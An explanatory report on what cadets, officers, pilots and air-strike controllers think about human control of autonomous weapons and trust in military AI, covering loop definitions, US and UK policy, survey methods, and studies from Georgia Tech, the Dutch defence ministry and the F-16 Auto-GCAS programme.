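# What military personnel say about human control of autonomous weapons and trust in military AI

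## Human control, trust and how they are measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan operations. Some weapons also use software to find and strike targets that no person has individually approved. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much of this people should control. In a smaller body of research, dating from 2007, researchers have surveyed and interviewed cadets, soldiers, pilots and senior officers about the control they want to keep and what makes them trust a machine. The results are hard to understand without defining some terms, partly because researchers, governments and respondents do not all use them in the same way.

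### Weapons that select and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone appears to fit the definition. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, its cameras and image-recognition software let it find and attack infantry and 47 types of military equipment programmed in beforehand.

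A decision-support system gives a human information or a recommendation, which the human may accept or reject. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), militaries can use such software to tell friendly forces from enemy ones, generate courses of action, route units, allocate supplies and set priorities for medical care. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify targets in sensor data, though its users still decide whether to strike. US forces have reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran.

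The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose software ranks 300 possible targets for a commander who has time to examine 20. The commander decides on every strike, but the software has in effect ruled out the other 280. Partly for this kind of reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes counting software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons already in service could act with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how crews operate them.

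### In, on and off the loop

The most common way to describe human control is by the person's place in a "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting. In a hypothetical case, a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit in 50 seconds, and the ship must fire its interceptor within 40.

With a human in the loop, the defensive system tracks an incoming missile, classifies it and works out a firing solution, but fires only after an officer approves. If the officer hesitates, the missile arrives before the system fires.

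With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself, but the officer watches and can stop it. If the officer hesitates, the system launches the interceptor, which is good if the radar track is a missile but disastrous if it is an airliner.

When the human is off the loop, nobody approves or supervises individual shots. A commander activated the system earlier, perhaps for one sector of sky and one class of fast, low-flying objects. The crew learns of an engagement when it hears the launch.

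The arrangements differ mostly in what happens when the human does nothing, but also in how well they work under pressure. If six missiles arrive together, an officer in the loop has less than seven seconds to approve each shot, and it is doubtful how much the officer can weigh in that time. This is why navies accepted automatic fire for close defence long before the present debate. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, explains that guns such as the American Phalanx can detect, track and intercept incoming threats at machine speed, within limits that commanders authorise beforehand. The article distinguishes this defensive autonomy, which is aimed at objects, from offensive autonomy aimed at people.

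Writers do not keep to these definitions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes the human as "on the loop" when people supervise an algorithm's recommendations. Under the definitions above, that is decision support, and if the system waits for a person's approval, the human is in the loop.

The definition of "autonomous" has also shifted. Britain for years reserved the word for a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords committee, pointed out that this definition seemed to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI, while the broader one used elsewhere includes systems that already exist. Britain dropped the old wording in 2022. The UK Government's 2024 submission to the United Nations then described "fully autonomous" weapons as those operating without "context appropriate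 human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Under that description, a weapon cannot be fully autonomous if ministers judge its human involvement appropriate, whatever it does after launch. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence adopted a broader definition for a review of its regulations, covering anything that can sense, decide and act with "some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the same Lords committee, doubted that the parties would ever agree on a universal definition, because they define the terms to suit their interests.

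Survey answers about human control are hard to interpret because respondents may understand the same phrase differently. If two officers agree that "a human must stay in the loop", one may mean that a person must fire the weapon and the other that a supervisor must be able to stop it, but the results will show agreement.

### What "meaningful" and "appropriate" are meant to add

The loop terms describe whether a person acts, but not whether that person knows enough to exercise meaningful control. A commander who approves a recommended strike without understanding the reasons for it is in the loop but controls very little. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* gives this rubber-stamping as its example of control that is not meaningful, and contrasts it with Australian artillery practice, which lets a computer generate firing data but requires an independent manual check against maps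 and safety traces before anyone fires.

Campaigners and many diplomats call the missing part "meaningful human control". *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a statement by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against such weapons, names two conditions that it regards as widely recognised. People must control how long and over what area a system operates, and they must understand its target profile, meaning the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, including what might trigger it by mistake. A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each attack. For example, a crew that switches on an automatic gun for two minutes over empty sea arguably has more control than an analyst who approves a strike every seven seconds.

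The American phrase is "appropriate human judgment." Lushenko, drawing on the political scientist Heather Roff, interprets this as stressing a commander's capacity to weigh the merits and limits of using a technology, whereas meaningful control concerns the time and place of a particular operation. He adds that people often use the two terms interchangeably and that it is unclear how to measure either. "Appropriate" also lets the required amount of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, which suits a military with very different weapons but makes it hard to tell when it has broken the rule.

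US policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which says weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot, and Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it prohibits no particular weapon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have been published. A Senate panel has meanwhile proposed making "appropriate" more specific through supervision, a means to intervene or stop, and records, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Britain's policy, which dates from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack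 targets. Ministers said in an answer on the website Parallel Parliament that this involvement runs "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment", so it too can occur well before a weapon is fired. In April 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard again ruled out autonomous capabilities without such involvement. At the end of May, the armed forces minister Al Carns told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not hold back. He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and the wording gives him some support, since the policy never mentions a loop. In June, the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promised new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. Britain has changed prime minister since then, and a Foreign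 Office answer of 20 October, UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), repeated the commitment to "safe, legal and ethical" use without announcing a new rule.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Trust here means willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to perform reliably. Reliance means acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lushenko combines the two by defining trust as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected. This makes trust easier to measure, but it hides cases in which what people believe about a system does not match how they use it.

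People's trust in a system commonly differs from their reliance on it. For example, a sergeant and a lieutenant might both have software that marks enemy vehicles in drone images. The sergeant thinks it is excellent and rates her trust in it six out of seven, but she never opens it because she can count the vehicles on the road from her post. The lieutenant, who works at headquarters, rates his trust at two out of seven, but he has only ten minutes to go through 200 images, so he passes on whatever the software has marked. A questionnaire would show that the sergeant trusts the software more, but a log of its use would include only the lieutenant.

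We can't tell from either fact whether they are right. That depends on whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Suppose the software labels 90 of 100 images correctly in daylight and 55 of 100 at dusk, while the lieutenant, working alone, gets 80 and 70 right. Over 200 images, half from each time of day, he gets 145 right if he always follows the software and 150 if he always ignores it. If he follows it by day and overrules it at dusk, he gets 160, so knowing when to trust the software helps him more than simply trusting it more.

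Miscalibration comes in two forms. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, as a case of aversion. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgment. The case suggests that a human veto can sometimes make things less safe.

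The two errors are not simply opposites. Someone who defers to the machine on everything cannot also be averse to it, as Kahn and colleagues note, but someone who resists bad advice may readily accept good advice. They also cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied, which gives users more occasions to practise doubting it.

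Bias is also harder to diagnose than the definition implies. In the daylight example, following the software is the right policy, even though the lieutenant still makes ten errors in every hundred images. To conclude that people over-rely on a machine, a researcher needs a comparison, such as how they treat the same advice from a human.

### Four ways of finding out

Most of the surveys use agreement scales, which ask respondents how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement such as "I would accept an autonomous system choosing its own targets". Scales are cheap, they work with large groups, and researchers can repeat them word for word years later or in another country. But they measure opinions about a sentence, and when it contains the word "autonomous", each respondent has to imagine what the machine is. Military respondents may also give the answer they think their service expects.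 Lushenko thinks this social desirability bias is likely to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders set the norms that subordinates follow when adopting new technology.

A conjoint experiment avoids part of this problem. Respondents rate invented profiles whose features vary at random. In the experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023, the profiles described AI systems for strategic decisions, which differed in features such as their purpose, their precision, the degree of human control and who oversaw them. Because of the random variation, the researcher can estimate the effect of human control by subtracting the average rating of profiles without it from the average rating of profiles with it. If the averages were 4.6 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale (invented figures), the effect would be half a point. Respondents don't have to say whether they value human control, because the researcher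 infers this from their ratings. But they are still judging a written description of a hypothetical system, based only on the features that the researcher chose to include, and a half-point gain in stated trust does not show that anyone would act differently.

Behavioural tasks measure conduct directly. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets to identify a target in an imaginary military scenario, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often cadets abandon a correct answer for wrong advice (automation bias) and how often they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice (aversion). The adviser was chosen at random, so the researchers can compare responses to the algorithm with responses to the human. This comparison is needed because cadets who give way equally to a human may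 just be unsure of the target. The weakness is the setting, because the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, without the danger to life, fatigue or waiting commander that the Vincennes crew faced when they went wrong.

Interviews can reveal things that researchers did not think to ask about. A soldier who has spent three weeks with a robot, for example, can explain that he stopped using it because it was loud, a reason no scale would have included. Interviews can also reach the few people who have used a system in practice. But the samples are small, the interviewer chooses the participants, and people cannot always recall accurately why they relied on something. Lushenko complains that the limited work on military attitudes often rests on "qualitative and non-falsifiable methods". This criticism is fair when a study generalises from 20 interviews to soldiers as a whole,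 but weaker when the aim is to learn how a particular tool fails in use.

### Who gets asked

Soldiers are difficult to survey because researchers need a commander's permission and units are busy or abroad. Military students are easier to reach because they are in classrooms, often the researchers' own. Much of this literature therefore describes cadets, who have not yet served as officers, and mid-career or senior officers at staff and war colleges. Lushenko works at the US Army War College and surveyed officers there and at its naval counterpart. One of Kahn's co-authors, Laura Resnick Samotin, works at the US Military Academy at West Point, where the team recruited cadets through a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus credit worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points; 236 completed the survey.

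War-college officers' views matter because these officers help turn policy into plans and will have some say in which systems their services adopt. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are a fair proxy for future commanders because the Army draws its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point. The compulsory course gave them a range of participants, not just engineers. However, 293 cadets never completed the survey, and their views on AI may differ from those of the volunteers.

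The larger gap is in rank and experience. Enlisted soldiers and sergeants, who operate much of the equipment, do not attend war colleges, and cadets have usually only read about the targeting systems they give opinions on. Cadets have also been taught, at least in outline, what to think about these systems. West Point's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine", and the cadets took the survey at the end of that year, in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect sound training, but the cadets may also have been repeating what they remembered their instructors wanting to hear.

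## The first surveys: Georgia Tech and the Dutch defence ministry

Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), studied how far people would accept robots that kill. Their *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007) compared the views of people with military experience to those of robotics researchers, policymakers and the general public. In a 2008 paper on the robotics researchers alone, they wrote that they knew of no earlier formal survey of this kind. The US Army Research Office paid for the work as part of a project that also aimed to build an "artificial conscience" to keep military robots within the laws of war.

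Moshkina and Arkin could not afford to post questionnaires to a random sample, so they advertised. They reached roboticists through notices in their professional society's newsletter and magazine and handouts at conferences. They reached everyone else through internet discussion groups, press articles in outlets such as The Economist and Military History Magazine, Arkin's talks, and handouts to the university's army cadets. They also emailed 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, 13 of whom responded. When the survey closed in October 2007, they had 430 usable responses, from 234 people with experience of robotics research, 127 with military experience, 69 with experience of policymaking and 116 with none of these.

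The groups add up to more than 430 because they overlap. In this survey, "military" means anyone who reported military experience, and about half of that group had also done robotics research. These roughly 63 people were 27 per cent of the roboticists.

### A soldier, a soldier's robot and a robot on its own

Respondents judged a human soldier and two kinds of robot, which Arkin and Moshkina define in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007). A robot acting as an extension of a human soldier is under the direct authority of a person who decides on lethal force, so a human is in the loop. An autonomous robot needs people only for "high-level mission tasking" and then makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. This category is the closest to a human off the loop. The survey had no separate category for a robot with a human on the loop.

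Moshkina and Arkin asked whether it was acceptable to use each kind of fighter in six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat. They also asked whether it was acceptable for each kind to take human life, consistent with the laws of war, in open or covert operations at home or abroad. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed or strongly agreed. These are the averages Moshkina and Arkin reported, taken across the roles for the first set of questions and across the situations for the second.

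| Group | Roles: soldier | Roles: robot as extension | Roles: autonomous robot | Killing: soldier | Killing: robot as extension | Killing: autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military experience | 87 | 79 | 55 | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| Robotics researchers | 86 | 74 | 53 | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| Policymakers | 92 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| General public | 80 | 70 | 43 | 64 | 49 | 25 |

The military group accepted killing by an autonomous robot far more often than the public did (44 per cent against 25 per cent), but it also accepted killing by human soldiers more often. In every group, acceptance was between 34 and 39 percentage points lower for an autonomous robot than for a soldier, although the public's acceptance fell by a larger proportion. Much of the apparent military enthusiasm for autonomous robots therefore seems to reflect a greater readiness to accept killing in war at all.

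In the military group, acceptance of killing fell by 9 points when a soldier controlled a robot, and by another 26 when the robot made the decision. Respondents seem to have objected much more to losing the human decision than to using a robot.

The averages across roles need some care because they combine roles that involve only observation with roles that may involve force. In the military group, 85 per cent accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance. For crowd control, only 32 per cent accepted an autonomous robot, while 78 per cent accepted a soldier. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people reject robots for roles in which the robots might use force on non-combatants. The figures for killing are a better guide to opinion on autonomous weapons, and they also varied by setting. Half of the military group accepted an autonomous robot taking life in open war abroad, but only 29 per cent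 did for covert operations at home.

The survey's wording favoured the robot. When they asked about roles, Moshkina and Arkin specified that the autonomous robot would be "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier". When they asked about killing, they specified that it would be lawful. Respondents who doubted that a robot could tell a combatant from a civilian had to set that doubt aside before answering. Even with these assurances, 56 per cent of all respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots.

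Sixty per cent of the military group agreed that a robot might refuse an unethical order from a human, about the same share as in the whole sample. Moshkina and Arkin conclude that respondents thought ethical behaviour more important than keeping the robot under human control. They read too much into the answer. A robot that refuses an order to fire adds a second veto to the human's, and someone can want that veto without wanting the robot to choose targets.

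### Who answers for a mistake

Moshkina and Arkin also asked who would be responsible if each kind of fighter killed someone in error. When the robot was under a soldier's control, 85 per cent of the military group held that soldier significantly or very significantly responsible. Sixty per cent said the same of higher-level military authorities, 35 per cent of the robot's designer and 10 per cent of the robot itself.

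With no controlling soldier to blame for the autonomous robot's actions, respondents put more responsibility on higher-level authorities and the robot's designer. In the military group, 72 per cent held the designer responsible, double the earlier share, and 71 per cent held higher-level authorities responsible, while 33 per cent blamed the robot. Some of this shift may come from the answer options, since the soldier, whom respondents had blamed most, was no longer on the list. The list also left out the officer who sent the robot out, unless respondents counted that officer among the higher-level authorities. But the pattern fits a common worry among critics of autonomous weapons that it becomes hard to say whose mistake it was when no soldier makes the decision.

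### A convoy near Mosul

Ten years later, Ilse Verdiesen ran an experiment with staff of the Dutch defence ministry for her master's thesis at Delft, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017). The Royal Netherlands Army had posted her to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for her research. She asked how much agency people see in autonomous weapons and which moral values they think are at stake. She defined agency as the capacity to think, set goals, choose freely and carry out a plan.

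Each respondent read one of three versions of a short story. A drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq detects a vehicle approaching at high speed. It sees four people with large weapon-shaped objects and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four and five children playing near the road. The first version described the drone as "human operated" and the second as "autonomous". The third added that the autonomous drone deliberates between options and weighs the pros and cons. The versions were otherwise identical.

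Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on, and the army's internal website carried a notice. In 16 days in June 2017 she collected 239 usable responses, 149 from military personnel and 90 from civilian employees of the ministry. She had expected military personnel to regard an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other. Before collecting the data, she therefore registered the hypothesis that they would see no more agency in the plain autonomous drone than in the human-operated one. Respondents instead saw significantly more agency in the autonomous drone. The extra sentence about deliberation raised the score only slightly further, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

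Verdiesen concludes that people regard these weapons as more than tools, but her questions make this hard to establish. One asked respondents how far they agreed that the drone "decides independently if its goal should be to eliminate the vehicle". Someone who has read about an autonomous drone may agree because that is what "autonomous" means, while someone who has read about a human operator has good reason to disagree. The autonomous drone's higher score may therefore show only that respondents understood the story.

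*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports average answers to moral questions about a human-operated drone and two autonomous versions, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the drone's actions respected human dignity was 36 for the human-operated drone and 28 and 24 for the autonomous versions. Average agreement that the drone could be trusted to act correctly in future was 41 for the human-operated drone and 30 for both autonomous versions. Respondents also worried more about the autonomous drone (67 and 72, against 53) and supported its use less.

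However, respondents did not think the autonomous strike was less fair or more harmful. Equal harm is expected, since the same people died in each version. But respondents saw less respect for dignity in the autonomous strike, even though its target and result were identical. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, whatever the consequences. These defence employees seem to have partly shared that objection.

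Respondents agreed more with the statement "The drone is to blame for the action" when a human operated the drone (23, against 15 and 18), though all three scores are low. Verdiesen and colleagues call this surprising. Respondents probably took "the drone" to include its operator, which would give them a person to blame. Verdiesen had asked about the commander's blame in her pilot studies but dropped the question from the final one, so it is unknown whether her respondents would have blamed commanders, as many did in the Georgia Tech survey.

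### Do the Dutch data show deference to machines?

Lushenko says the results of his experiment on how American officers rate imagined AI systems contradict scholars who claim that service members "uncritically defer to machines for decision-making". He cites only Verdiesen's thesis for this claim.

Verdiesen's data do not support the claim that military personnel defer to machines. Her respondents had no machine's advice to follow or reject, and only judged a strike that had already happened. Her closest measure was trust, which was 11 points lower for the autonomous drone. Telling respondents that the drone weighed its options did not raise their trust. One respondent spoke against deference, adding that "a commander in the field should always have the last call".

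The defence staff also did not appear more credulous than civilians. Verdiesen and colleagues ran the same scenarios with 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The civilians' trust was between 40 and 43 in all three versions, whereas the defence staff's trust was lower for the autonomous drone. Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly because neither is representative.

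Lushenko's complaint about non-falsifiable methods does not fit the thesis well either. Its main study was a randomised experiment with a hypothesis registered in advance, which the results falsified. Other parts were qualitative, including interviews with six experts to find out which values mattered, and Verdiesen admits that she made the final selection by judgment, not by an objective rule. Lushenko's own finding, that officers trust AI more when a human keeps some control, is closer to hers than he suggests.

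### What samples like these can support

Moshkina and Arkin ran significance tests only on the roboticists, whom they thought they had reached reasonably well, and called the rest of their results, including the military figures, mostly descriptive. Even a random sample of 127 people would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the two-point gap between military respondents and roboticists on autonomous robots in the various roles is too small to show a real difference. Answers also varied with nationality. Among the roboticists, those raised in the United States were much readier to accept killing in war, by soldiers or robots, than those raised elsewhere. If the military group contained more Americans than the public group did, it would look more permissive for that reason alone.

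Eighty-seven people also gave incomplete answers, and 43 per cent of them stopped at the first questions about using soldiers and robots in war. Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable. The true level of acceptance may therefore be lower than the published one. The order of preference is more reliable, because the same respondents judged the soldier and both robots, and all four groups put the autonomous robot last.

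The Dutch experiment assigned its versions at random, so the 11-point gap in trust is fair evidence that a drone's autonomy lowered trust among these respondents. The evidence is weaker because the groups were uneven, with 96 people completing the plain autonomous version and only 64 the human-operated one. Verdiesen suggests that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and gave up when they read about an ordinary drone, or that the software distributed the versions badly. If people did give up, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the story they read.

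The size of the gap may differ in other situations. Verdiesen used only the story in which children die, because it had produced the clearest effects in her pilot studies. Trust could be quite different after a strike that harms no civilians. The sample also cannot represent the Dutch armed forces. Its 239 respondents were reached through colleagues of colleagues, 95 per cent were men, and more than a third were civilians. Because the survey link was anonymous, Verdiesen could not rule out that some people answered twice or that the link was shared outside the ministry.

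The two studies can't be compared to show whether military opinion cooled between 2007 and 2017, because they measured different things. The 44 per cent from Georgia Tech is the share of people who accepted lawful killing by an autonomous robot, whereas the Dutch score of 30 is an average rating of trust in a drone that had just killed five children. In 2019, researchers asked Australian cadets a different question again, whether they would deploy alongside robots.

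## Pilots and ground controllers judge systems already in service

American F-16 pilots and the troops who direct air strikes have judged systems already in service, whose failure could kill them, while the people surveyed by Moshkina, Arkin and Verdiesen judged robots and drones on paper. The pilots' system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), takes the controls when a crash is imminent and returns them once the danger has passed. The Air Force brought it into the fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Also in 2014, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider began asking troops who direct air strikes whether they wanted a drone or a crewed aircraft overhead.

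### When the F-16 takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or black out in a hard turn. Older safety systems sounded a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot. A conscious pilot may also miss the warning or make the wrong recovery, and false alarms reduce trust, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Auto-GCAS flies the recovery itself. Engineers began developing it by 1983. It met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the lives it might save, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on an air-safety investigators' website.

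The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and estimates how long the aircraft has before it hits the ground. As that time runs down, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight data over the view outside. If the pilot has not pulled away by the last acceptable moment, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at 5 G, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the ground.

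The hard part was deciding when the software should act. The aircraft crashes if it acts too late, but acting too early ruins a low attack run that the pilot had under control. To find out how early was too early, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so that engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Engineers call the result the "nuisance budget", which is the time between the pilots' own limit and the last instant at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. If pilots would pull up 1.5 seconds before that instant (an invented figure), the software has 1.5 seconds in which to act, and pilots will regard anything earlier as a nuisance.

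The designers of Auto-GCAS put doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft first, not interfering with the mission second, and avoiding the ground third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. A version that acted earlier might prevent a few more crashes if pilots left it on, but fewer overall if more of them switched it off.

Pilots can turn the system off during operations, which is the override that Lyons and colleagues describe. The system starts a recovery without anyone's approval. An alert pilot watching the chevrons is roughly on the loop, since he can pull up himself or turn the system off before a recovery starts. A pilot who has blacked out is out of the loop, and engineers built the system partly for this case.

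### From test pilots to squadrons

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California for 20 minutes to an hour each. The pilots cared most that the system did not activate when they did not need it. They also mentioned its reliability, the warning from the chevrons, and the recovery, which resembled the one they had learned to fly. The engineers had designed the system so that it would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind.

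These pilots were inclined to favor the system. They had worked on its development, and Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute its success partly to how closely the engineers and test pilots agreed. They had also watched it work many times; one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots in ordinary squadrons had little of this experience when they received the finished system.

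The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore began a four-year field study of squadron pilots in 2015. Its researchers visited 13 bases in the first two years, six of them twice (Lyons 2017, *Trust in Automation Research*). The table shows the results for the first three years (Lyons 2021, *Trust Research in AFRL*).

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Level of trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
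|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Lyons describes trust in words and gives no average scores, so his account shows that trust rose but not by how much. His account of the first year is also less favorable than that of Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017). *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* drew on the first year's interviews and found that pilots generally received the system well. The two accounts are compatible if most pilots approved of the idea but were unsure of the system itself. Lyons found that many pilots knew little about how it worked and that early errors had added to their doubts. Some units flew with it switched off, or turned it off for formation flying, so their pilots' trust had little effect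 on whether they relied on it.

### What changed the pilots' minds

Stories of saved aircraft changed opinion more than anything else. In February 2015 the press credited Auto-GCAS with its first save, an F-16 over Syria. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out during practice combat with his instructor, and the system rolled his aircraft upright and raised its nose with a few thousand feet to spare. He remembered "just waking up and hearing 'recover,'" according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. A video of the incident circulated among the squadrons. Lyons calls it the tipping point of the second year and says it had become "kind of legendary" by the third. By April 2017 the system had four saves.

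Most of this experience was second-hand. Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never had the system activate on them. They had heard the stories and seen the video, and many had also flown the manoeuvre using a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which performs a recovery when the pilot asks for one. From the second year, pilots had instructions to use it in training, which let them feel what the software would do without being in real danger.

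The system's reputation also helped, because pilots respected the test pilots who had approved it and accepted the argument for having it, since crashes of this kind had killed colleagues. It also mattered whether pilots got a technical explanation for the system's errors. A new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern in the second year, but trust still rose, and by the third year a fix was on its way. Lyons says that pilots by then understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it. This suggests that pilots will tolerate some faults if they know when to expect them.

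The surveys show the same reasons in less detail. Pilots rated statements on seven-point scales, including four that measured trust, such as "I can count on Auto-GCAS to work when needed". In the first year, trust was most closely related to pilots' beliefs about the system's performance (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match) and their sense of benefiting from it (0.55). It was much less closely related to understanding how the system worked (0.23). When Lyons estimated each belief's effect with the others held constant, only performance and benefits clearly predicted trust in the first year, and only performance did in the second.

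The result for performance partly reflects how the statements were worded. One performance statement was "Auto-GCAS is reliable", and a pilot who agrees with that would almost have to agree that he can count on it to work. The result for understanding is more surprising, because pilots praised the chevrons highly in interviews. Lyons suspects that by the second year nearly all pilots gave high ratings for understanding, leaving too little variation for an effect to show.

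High trust can also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who expected the system to save them might fly more recklessly, or use the chevrons to judge how low they could go. The surveys therefore included statements such as "Auto-GCAS allows me to fly lower to the ground". Pilots who trusted the system more were only slightly more likely to agree (correlations of 0.14 and 0.18), and neither correlation was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on pilots admitting to flying dangerously, and the correlations do not show how many admitted it.

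### How much of the rise came from experience

Over the three years, the system and the group of pilots surveyed changed along with the pilots' experience. The laboratory passed pilots' complaints to the engineers, who improved the system, so pilots in the third year were partly rating a better product. The number of pilots who answered the survey also fell from 142 to 77, and Lyons lists attrition among the difficulties of the study. If pilots who disliked the system were more likely to stop answering, the survey would overstate the rise in trust.

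The laboratory had also helped to develop Auto-GCAS with NASA, the Air Force Test Center and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, so it was not a neutral observer. Lyons advises anyone introducing such a system to "own the narrative" by sharing success stories and videos, though he also tells them to share failures. The people measuring trust were therefore also trying to increase it. This would matter less if there were a yearly count of how often pilots switched the system off, which would show whether they came to rely on it more. Lyons mentions pilots switching it off only for the first year.

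Still, dropouts and publicity probably do not explain the whole change. Lyons found the same trend in interviews with more than 100 pilots each year, and the reasons pilots gave changed along with their opinions, from confusion about the system to specific knowledge of what it did. For decades, pilots had resisted the idea of a machine taking control, but most seem to have accepted it within about three years of getting a system that worked.

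### A pilot in the cockpit or a pilot far away

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 people from all the US services who depend on aircraft that someone else flies. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft to strike targets near friendly troops. Others were joint fires observers, who supply targeting information but have no authority to control a strike. Macdonald and Schneider found respondents through other respondents, and in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) they call the result a "snapshot" of this snowball sample. They first described the findings in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017 and published the full study in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

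The armed drones of the time were the Predator and related aircraft such as the larger Reaper. A human crew flew each one by remote control, watched the ground through its cameras and fired its missiles. The software did not choose targets. Respondents who compared a drone with a jet were therefore comparing two human pilots, one above the battle and the other in a control station elsewhere. Lushenko places the research among studies of "semi-autonomous drones", which overstates its relevance to decisions made by machines.

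Respondents said which kind of aircraft they would prefer for air strikes in various hypothetical situations. Their preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. Almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft in that case, according to a passage quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63 per cent did so when the danger was high for both the aircrew and the ground troops. In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s, which are built to support ground troops, and one A-10 with a pilot aboard. The controllers chose the single crewed aircraft.

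Part of the explanation was that a drone's camera gives its crew a sharp but narrow picture, known as the "soda straw" view, while a pilot overhead can look around. In a reply to the research, the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) treated the narrow view as an engineering problem that better drones could solve.

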